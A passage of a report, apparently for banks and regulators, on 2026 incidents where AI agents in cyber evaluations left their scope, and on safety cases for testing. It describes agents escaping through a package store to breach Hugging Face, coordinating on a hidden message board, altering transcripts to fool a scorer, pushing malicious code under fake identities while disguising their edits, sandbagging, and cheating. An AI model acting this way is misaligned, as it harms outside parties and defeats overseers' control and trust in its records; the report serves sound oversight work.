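Other developers also had trouble with Irregular's tests. Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave it internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited an unnamed person who said it had changed the victim's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that Meta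 has not confirmed those changes. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, according to a news report relayed by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names OpenAI as another developer whose models compromised outsiders in Irregular's tests. The Hugging Face evaluation ran on OpenAI's own research systems, so this would be a separate case. Irregular stressed to Semafor that there had been no "sandbox escape", meaning no model had broken out of a sealed environment. That helps locate the fault, but it makes little difference to the companies whose systems the models entered. The cases also show how one supplier can introduce the same weakness into several developers' tests. Banks that hire the same few firms to build their test sites would share such a weakness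 too.

### Agents that went beyond their task

OpenAI's test site was much more restricted. Its evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, and OpenAI ran it without the filters it puts on released models. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access and was not supposed to contact the others. But all the agents could reach one internal service, a store they installed software packages from.

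OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and it published a technical report in August. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package store to reach the internet, then used credentials they found exposed there. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the server workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at a company that OpenAI does not name and took over a machine that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing firm.

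METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside the package store. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the other agents.

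OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents did it. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents already had a way to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the answers improperly, although no such check existed. METR's account explains more of the messages. If it is right, the incident was harder to anticipate, because the agents attacked a real company to get around an obstacle they had only inferred.

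Although the agent got deep into Hugging Face's systems, it "wasn't trying to break things," said Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's post-mortem. He said it behaved somewhat cautiously as it worked out what it could do (Fortune, 2026).

The AISI case differs because the testers deliberately gave the agents internet access. They wanted the agents to be able to download tools, and they wanted to measure what the models could do under conditions similar to a capable human attacker's. They also had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. A sandbox protected AISI's other systems, and the agents did not try to break out of it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

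In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant. AISI later evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and recorded out-of-scope attacks in a full simulation.

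Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and 43 of the 122 runs. The other two actions came from one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also had a smaller part in the Hugging Face break-in. The AISI runs were not fully separate, because later agents found and used accounts left behind by an earlier agent. Most of the actions also came from one agent's sustained effort. A general rate is therefore hard to infer from 10 runs in 122, even before allowing for sampling error.

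In nearly all the well-documented cases, agents misbehaved after the intended way to solve the task had failed or looked impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Two of Anthropic's models turned to real companies when they could not reach their simulated targets. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules. AISI cautions that this is only part of the explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

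Nobody knows before a security test whether a bank's code contains a flaw that the model can exploit, so any such test may give the model an impossible task.

The developers argue that their released products are much safer. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under its production harness and instructions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. These are the companies' own results, but it is plausible that the released products are safer, since all the tests had removed some protection. The results are less reassuring for a security test, which may need looser safeguards. Safety training alone was not enough in Anthropic's three incidents, where the Claude models had kept that training and lacked only the additional filters and monitoring.

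### Equipment that fails under ordinary testing

Industrial control systems are the computers that operate valves, motors, breakers and other machinery. Many controllers are designed to handle a small set of routine messages and may freeze or act unpredictably when they receive something else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes several accidents caused this way in SP 800-82, its guide to securing these systems.

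Two of the accidents began with a ping sweep, a scan that sends a short message to every address on a network to see which machines respond. During one sweep, a robotic arm about nine feet long came out of standby and swung through 180 degrees. The only person in the room was out of its reach. At a chip factory, staff ran a sweep to inventory the network. The sweep froze a production system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

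A natural gas utility had a more serious accident when it hired consultants to run a penetration test on its office network. They strayed into a part of the network connected directly to the pipeline controls and locked up the control system. The utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours, and its customers lost service. The accident happened because human specialists went outside the network they were hired to test and because the control system was fragile.

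NIST's accounts are short and don't name the companies. They come from a 2005 paper by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, so newer equipment may withstand testing better. But utilities keep control equipment for decades, and a bank's old settlement software may have similar weaknesses that nobody has triggered.

Running many agents at once can itself add to this risk. On 4 July, a week before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic through the package store that it stopped working. A developer's evaluations cannot rule out a similar failure at a bank, because that depends on how much traffic the bank's system can handle.

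### Credentials and data that spread

Access obtained in one run often became available to others. OpenAI's agents posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board, where hundreds of agents in supposedly separate runs could obtain them. The agents also copied private data, some of it encrypted, into public Hugging Face repositories. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access.

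Stopping a run is therefore not enough to end the risk from it, because anything the agents have left on shared systems can help the next model, which may be more capable. A bank that tests successive versions of a model on the same network would face this problem.

Test records can be sensitive too, because a transcript of a successful break-in may contain enough detail for someone to repeat it. Anthropic said it would publish a lightly redacted transcript of the software package incident but could not yet release others, to protect the affected organisations.

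None of these cases involves the leak of an institution's own list of unrepaired flaws, so the risk of such a leak is inferred rather than documented.

### Warnings that came late or went unheeded

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. An agent in a training run first tried to get internet access through the package store on 8 May. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team saw some of the activity. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store to post messages to each other. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

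After the outage on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package store. They took the store offline and repaired the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were communicating by a new route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says its incident-response leaders did not see the significance of the message board. A stop rule covering contact between agents would have ended the June run two weeks before the break-in.

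Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's own systems led it to credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's investigation, and on 20 July it realised that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in.

Anthropic took longer to find its incidents. The earliest of the three it disclosed in July dated from April, and it found all three on 24 July, during a review that OpenAI's announcement had prompted. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. A fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems in January, came to light only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic says its transcript scan found no other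 case as severe.

AISI did better, as its security team noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran, and general network monitoring picked up the misconduct only three days after it began.

Reading transcripts after a test is also not fully reliable, because the records in them can be altered. METR found altered records of what an agent had done in about 7 percent of the OpenAI transcripts it examined. The alterations it found were small attempts aimed at the automated scorer, but METR could not rule out having missed more skilful ones.

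The table sorts the cases by type of failure. A dash means that the accounts cited here describe no such failure.

| Case | Wrong boundary | Model exceeding its scope | Fragile target | Leaked findings or data | Late detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in the package store | Yes, knowingly | Package store overloaded | Credentials, private data and code | Warnings from May, link found on 20 July |
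| Anthropic, three July disclosures | Internet on by mistake | Yes, mostly in the belief that targets were simulated | – | Credentials and live data | Up to about three months |
| Meta | Internet on by mistake | Yes | – | – | – |
| Google | Probably a similar error | Yes | – | – | – |
| AISI | Internet on by choice | Yes | – | Accounts left for later agents | Three days |
| Gas utility | Testers strayed into the control network | No model involved | Pipeline controls locked up | – | – |

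### Gaps in the record

Most of what is known comes from the companies whose models did the damage. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to advertise how powerful the tools were. That seems less likely in the Hugging Face case, because the company announced the break-in before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. The developers' explanations of why the break-in happened are harder to check than the order of events.

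METR's investigation is the best outside check, but it was tightly limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the main model involved, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI set the period under review and could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. The agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or the extent of the security damage. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly out of fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

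The other cases have had less scrutiny. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents, and AISI planned a similar review. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm has fixed the problems, although its audit was still under way. Huo (2026) called Meta's public statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

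A bank cannot use the published figures to estimate how often such incidents would happen in its own tests, because those tests might not resemble the ones counted. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, across many evaluations in which a model could have obtained internet access. AISI found 10 in 122, or about one in 12, but it counted attempts at a single hard challenge with the internet on and some filters off.

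None of these was a supervised test on a bank. Such a test might be safer, because staff could stop it and it would involve fewer agents, or it might be more dangerous, because the model could start next to systems that move money. The gas utility is the only case here where a critical institution's customers lost service, and people rather than an AI model carried out that test.

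## Writing down the safety claim the evidence must support

Anthropic counted about one harmful run in 23,500, while AISI counted about one in 12. Both counts covered multiple models, including Mythos 5, so anyone who asks whether Mythos 5 is safe has to specify under which conditions.

"Is the model safe?" has to become a claim that evidence could show to be false. The claim needs seven details:

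- the model version, since an update can change behaviour
- the harness, including which safeguards are switched on
- the target systems
- the task
- the duration, after which the claim lapses
- the harm to exclude
- the tolerated frequency of that harm, per run or per month.

Even careful developers leave some of these out. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). A team led by the safety engineer Stephen Barrett examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether "model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and filters. The case covered "internal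 deployment", which might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller claim for a fictional company called RobotCorp. The company makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software. The claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. If the model version, the software around it or its permissions change, the agent can't add code to RobotCorp's products until staff have checked it again.

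The weak point is the 1 in 10,000 figure, which the team admits it did not derive from anything. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) avoids numerical limits because nobody could yet evaluate them reliably, and a number would make the evidence seem more rigorous than it was. These are good reasons to distrust a stated probability of catastrophe, but they apply less to a limit on how often an agent leaves its scope, because a tester can define that event precisely and count the runs in which it happens.

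### The safety case

The safety case began in the British nuclear industry. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire, which led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Other hazardous industries followed, often after disasters such as the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant. The principle behind the modern system is that "those that create risk are best placed to manage it", according to Risktec's *Regulatory reform*. The operator therefore has to make the argument for safety, which the regulator examines, and in a test on a bank's systems the operator is the bank.

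*Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, divides a safety case into three parts. A claim is an assertion, for example that nuclear fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal running and foreseeable faults. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results and engineering calculations. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

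The argument is the easiest part to overlook because it is often a single unstated step. Goemans and colleagues call a common version of this step substitution. For example, a developer who wants to claim that a model is poor at finding software flaws shows that it failed a set of test exercises. This supports the claim only if the exercises and test conditions resemble real-world tasks and conditions. A bank takes a similar step when it assumes that an agent that stayed in scope in the developer's laboratory will also do so on the bank's machines.

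A reviewer can challenge a claim by looking for words that the two sides could read differently, as Barrett's team did with "severe harm", and can challenge an argument by looking for a case where the reasoning fails. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm. The reviewers answered with two accidents in which a single change got through ordinary controls without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed bad code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

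Judging evidence means checking whether the test measures the right thing, whether the result is solid, and whether it would hold in real use. DeepMind's evidence did worst on the last check. The reviewers judged that it gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked expert stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the same claim about deployment.

Specialists use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might fail. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why each defeater was raised, what it assumes and how badly it could damage the case. The record matters most when someone dismisses a defeater, because a later reviewer can then check why.

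The DeepMind review took six people about a day a week for three months, and a bank or supervisor may not have that long. But the team found some of the most serious gaps early, and says that with closer contact it could have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing information. If a request lacks any of the seven details, a supervisor can likewise reject it and ask for them before reading the evidence.

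### Which arguments survive for a model that is good at hacking

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the AI could not do the harm in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the claim is that it could not do the harm given the measures around it. In a trustworthiness argument, the claim is that it could do the harm but reliably won't. In a deference argument, people rely on other AI systems' judgment that the AI is safe. METR's experience with "often-unreliable" AI readers is a reason not to depend on deference yet.

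To make an inability argument, testers list the ways the model could cause harm and devise simpler tasks it would have to master first. They then show that the model fails those tasks even after special training on them. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, one such harm is helping a non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

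A bank chooses a model for a security test because it is good at finding security flaws. The skill that finds a flaw in the payment software can also find one in the test site's containment. A model too weak to threaten the site would probably be too weak to be worth testing with. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments, which claim a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause harm, would no longer be central once models crossed dangerous thresholds. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Barrett and colleagues concluded that such arguments were probably no longer viable for the most capable models. Nor would the argument hold for a somewhat weaker model, because Anthropic's models got into real organisations with only basic methods.

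Some narrow claims of inability remain true. An agent can't use a password it has no way to obtain, or send a payment from a machine with no link to the payment network. But these facts depend on how the bank builds the site, so they belong in a control argument.

A control argument pessimistically assumes that the agent will try its best strategy for escaping, and testers must show that this strategy fails. For RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues assumed an agent that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and knows the whole review process, but cannot alter the systems that check its work. A bank could likewise assume that the agent is as good as its best penetration tester and knows the site's design. It would then have to prove that any limit it places on the agent holds, such as being unable to change the logs.

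That proof is hard when the barrier is software, because a bank can't show that it contains no unknown flaws like those in OpenAI's package store. The bank can make a stronger case if it physically removes the connection, because the separation then doesn't depend on software that could have flaws.

A trustworthiness argument needs reliable tests of the model's behaviour in many circumstances, and a reason to think the model will behave the same way in use. Clymer and colleagues note that real use may differ from the tests, and that a rare input may trigger bad behaviour that the tests missed. Both problems could arise in a security test on a bank. Agents in the 2026 incidents mostly misbehaved when the intended way to solve a task had failed, so good conduct on solvable exercises is weak evidence of how an agent will behave after searching for a week and finding nothing. A model might also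 behave well only while it waits for a better opportunity to misbehave. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling this out would probably require fundamental advances in research.

So the bank needs a control argument, with evidence of trustworthiness as secondary support. Good evidence of trustworthiness is a reason to expect the agent to test the barriers less often, but it can't show that the barriers would hold.

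### The charge that AI safety cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI researchers borrowed the safety case without much of what makes it work. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers first list the hazards and change the design to remove or reduce them. Someone then formally accepts the risk that remains. The safety case develops alongside this work and stays in use until the system is retired.

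Work on an AI safety case usually begins once the model is finished, and the case for safety rests on tests not having found a serious enough problem. The York team compares this with judging an aircraft safe because it didn't crash in testing, without examining its design. They also found a gap in the cyber template, which places evidence directly beneath a claim about new kinds of attack with no argument connecting the two.

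The criticism is too harsh about what happens after release. Goemans and colleagues require monitoring for new attacks and a procedure for revising the case, while Clymer and colleagues want auditors who can withdraw approval when new evidence undermines it. The York team also grants that this work is a valuable way to think about deployment risks, and that many quantitative methods from older industries may not suit systems this unpredictable. The criticism about design is harder to answer, because tests on a finished model can't replace an account of what the developer did during training to make it less dangerous.

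The older method, the safety case, can also fail. A British military Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but staff at its home base did not know the document existed, and only one computer terminal gave full access to it. The official inquiry criticised safety cases written to argue that an aircraft is safe rather than to find out what might make it unsafe. ONR reproduces part of the inquiry's report as a warning to its inspectors.

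A bank can't change how the developer trained the model, but it designs the test site, so it can follow the older method in full there. It can start from the failures of 2026 and ask how each could happen on its own network. If the bank does this hazard analysis early enough, it can leave out components the agent doesn't need, such as a package store, and then nobody has to test or estimate how likely the agent is to break into them.

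### Oversight that does not come with the model

RobotCorp's managers would have liked to rely on DeepMind's work. In older industries, a supplier often provides a component safety case, which covers one part, and the buyer uses it in its own case for the whole system. For example, the supplier of a railway component states the conditions under which its safety claims hold, and the buyer has to meet them.

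Four people spent 12 weeks on the RobotCorp exercise, playing the safety experts and the executive who had to decide. DeepMind's safety case was of little use to them. Its threshold for harm, as the earlier reviewers had interpreted it, was 100 times higher than RobotCorp's, and it had unresolved defeaters. It also assumed that the model would work under DeepMind's own oversight, so Barrett and colleagues regard it as a control argument, though it was not labelled as one. They write that a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment".

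RobotCorp therefore had to design its own controls. It restricted the agent to the product development team, and planned checks on all code before it entered a product, with two human reviewers for changes that affected safety. It also planned physical limits on the robots that no software could override. RobotCorp had no evidence yet that these controls would work, so the executive now had to decide whether to pay for more work on them instead of whether to deploy the agent. A bank in the same position could approve building a test site without yet approving the test.

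In fairness to DeepMind, it wrote its case for internal use and made no promise to customers. The case may also have been only a research exercise. One could also reply that customers do get some oversight, because filters and monitoring can stay on when the model runs on the developer's service or in a cloud. But a security test may need looser safeguards, so the bank should get a written list of which safeguards will stay on, who will watch the alerts and how fast they will respond.

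Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply component safety cases, each covering one identified configuration. These would state the conditions of safe use, describe how the model can fail, and report its capabilities in enough detail for a customer to plan against an agent of that strength. They say that frontier developers do not currently provide such cases. Their exercise shows how much work the customer must do when the supplier provides no usable case. It doesn't prove that a customer can build a sound case alone, because it was fictional and unfinished, and much of its evidence was still "to be gathered".

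### An invented example: the payments bank

Consider an invented bank that processes payments for many other institutions. It wants an agent to search its payment system for exploitable flaws in 200 runs over a month, and proposes to use an isolated copy of the system. Its claim, with the version and settings filled in, would read:

*When this model version, in this harness, searches the isolated copy of the payment system for exploitable flaws in 200 runs over one month, an out-of-scope action will occur in at most 1 run in 1,000.*

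The bank has to define which out-of-scope actions count towards the limit. Here, an action counts once it reaches any system, person or data outside the written scope, even if it does no damage. An attempt that the site's controls block does not count, but staff record it as evidence about the agent. Taking over one of the controls does count, because the controls are not among the agent's targets.

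The tolerated frequency is less strict than it sounds. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one out-of-scope action during the month would be about 18 percent. RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000 covers its whole three months, though it applies to much worse harm. An 18 percent chance might be tolerable if the likely event is a stray request to an outside website, but not if it is an interruption to live payments. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower limits for more severe outcomes, so the bank should add a separate, much stricter claim about live payments. It also needs claims about leaked findings and crashes in the copy, since either could happen without any out-of-scope action.

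The limit can be met through the agent's behaviour, the site's controls or both. If the agent tries to leave its scope in 1 run in 50, the controls must hold in at least 19 of every 20 such runs. If it tries in 1 run in 10, they must hold in at least 99 of every 100. This arithmetic can mislead when the same weakness in the controls is present in every run, because an agent that finds it once may be able to use it again. The controls' average success rate would then overstate the protection they give.

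### The request file

The bank's claim depends on seven sub-claims. For each one, the table lists the document a regulator should request, who is likely to hold it, and what would refute the sub-claim.

| Sub-claim | Document to request | Who holds it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank will run the same model and harness that the evidence describes | Version number, active safeguards, tools and permissions, and a commitment to give notice of changes | Developer for the model, bank for the harness | An update, extra tool or missing filter that the tests did not cover |
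| The agent's instructions make its scope clear | Signed list of permitted systems, accounts and data, with the exact prompt | Bank | A target name that also belongs to a real outsider, or a shared system missing from the list |
| The agent rarely tries to leave its scope, even when it finds no flaws | Results of propensity evaluations, with settings, numbers of runs and transcripts of failures | Developer, and an AI security institute if it has tested the model | Frequent attempts in similar runs, or signs that the agent behaved well because it recognised a test |
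| The site would stop an agent this skilled | Network plan and report of an independent attempt to break out | Bank and any contractor that built the site | A working route to the internet, the live payment system or another run |
| Each run starts clean | Reset procedure and results of checks between runs | Bank or contractor | A password, file or account that survives from an earlier run |
| Staff would notice trouble and stop the run in time | Stop rules, staff rota and timed results of a drill | Bank | A planted out-of-scope action that staff miss or stop too late |
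| The records show what the agent did | Logging design and a comparison of transcripts with separate network logs | Bank, and developer for transcripts on its service | Logs that the agent can alter, or actions missing from its transcript |

The bank can produce most of these documents itself, but its contract must require the developer to supply the propensity results and the details of the model version. If the developer considers some of the evidence too sensitive to hand over, Barrett's review team recommends that the developer at least disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers. For the payments bank, an AI security institute could be that reviewer. If nobody outside the developer can see the evidence, the regulator should mark the sub-claim as unsupported.

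Each possible refutation, or defeater, also needs an entry in the file. Suppose the payments bank plans to give its agents a package store. The defeater is that the store may contain an unknown flaw, which is a concern because OpenAI's agents escaped through such a flaw. The entry should record the assumption that the agents need to install software during a run. The severity is high because one flaw could open a way out of every run. If the bank installs the software beforehand and removes the store, it can close the entry once someone has checked that the store is gone. If it keeps the store, the entry stays open and a named executive must accept the risk in writing. DeepMind listed defeaters to its own case but, according to the reviewers, did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

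The bank should be careful about having a language model write all this. ONR expects nuclear operators to disclose where they have used AI in a safety case and to make sure the result is fit for purpose. An agent that could edit the bank's file could also remove the evidence against itself, and Barrett and colleagues treat this kind of tampering as a risk in its own right. The bank should keep the file on a system the agent cannot reach, and people who know the payment system should check every entry.

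## Checking the evidence about the model

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra (the equivalent of Anthropic's model card) that the model stayed within its authorised scope more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same month, AISI found that Astra made unrequested attacks on outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings may be correct, because the tests differed. OpenAI's evidence included a simulation of over 54,000 of its own coding tasks, which would be more useful to a bank planning an operational trial. AISI set hacking challenges in which every earlier approach had failed, and its results would be more useful to a bank planning a security test.

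Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. An attack on an outsider during testing shows that the model can do it, but if testers see no attack, the model may be safe or the test may have been too easy, too short or too obviously a test. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the good results.

### Capability evaluations

AISI measures hacking skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to be sure the later version is better. The range was also an easy target. AISI describes it as a "small, weakly defended network", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

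AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and AISI did not deliberately build a route through it. The agent starts with a network connection but no login credentials and has to take control of the research department's Windows systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the results that AISI published on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

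Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits of the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching, and one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the agents reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. That mistake makes the result weaker evidence about outside attackers but more relevant to a bank, which would deliberately place the agent inside a network. The bank should design its test site for an agent that can take over a well-defended Windows network in less than a day. It can't infer from this test how the agent would fare against alert staff.

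A capability score shows the minimum a model can do. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable an agent appears, and better tools or a human guide could also improve its results. Sol's failures on Zero Energy show only that it could not solve the range with the budget and tools it had. They are poor evidence that a bank could safely put Sol on a similar network.

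Average scores can hide what a model does at its best. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model failed most of the firm's medium and hard challenges and all of the "Elite" ones. OpenAI still placed Astra at Critical, the highest cyber level on its own scale. OpenAI explained that, among other things, Astra had built a set of exploits that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The findings are compatible because Irregular reported results across many challenges, while OpenAI looked for particular feats. An agent needs only one working exploit to get out of a test site, so the bank should ask for the best result as well as the average.

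A model can also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could do worse on evaluations without being noticed. This is little evidence of whether Astra does so uninstructed. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. In July AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and an agent that finds a shortcut to the answer hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure.

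A reviewer can expose a weak capability evaluation by asking whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped. The answer should include the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools used. If the developer offers a low score as reassurance but cannot answer, the reviewer should disregard the score.

### Propensity evaluations

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI turned the summer's incidents into a test. The test has 100 scenarios in which an agent must solve a hacking challenge on named networks. The agent usually starts with a summary of its supposed earlier work, all of which has failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. In one scenario, the agent has to read a file on a firmware server, and the summary lists about twenty failed attempts.

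Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulates the test environment by writing the replies that the agent's commands would have produced, so the agent can't reach any real system. AISI ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run, and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyber misuse.

AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which someone reaches a target by corrupting software that the target depends on. Astra used this approach without anyone suggesting it. In a typical case, the agent found that the target used an open-source project, wrote malicious code for that project and created a fake account. It then asked the project's maintainer to accept the code, sometimes after sending harmless contributions to build trust.

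Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). But AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Many runs ended while the agent was still trying to open an account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

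Two of AISI's follow-up results bear directly on how a bank should set up a test. Both come from the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct in early trials, so the rates are higher than average:

- AISI added one line to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Any bank should include such a line, but it can't rely on it.
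- Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated that reply as permission in 44 percent of runs. A bank's harness should send such requests to a person or refuse them automatically.

AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives results for eight models on the same evaluation. The figures for Astra and Sol differ slightly from the September figures. The last column shows the main reason found in each model's written reasoning when it did not complete an attack.

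| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
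| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would have been out of scope or harmful, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no workable way to attack. OpenAI's next two models were more capable, and their rates were 7 and 32 percent. AISI thinks growing capability may partly explain the increase. If a developer reports that its model never left its scope, a reviewer should ask what stopped it.

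A model's answers about what it would do are much weaker evidence than its observed behavior. AISI used the record of the July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source maintainer, to restart the task in simulation just before the malicious code went in. AISI added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When asked about the situation separately, Mythos 5 increasingly said that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When allowed to continue the task, it attacked in every sample. Even after AISI added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm.

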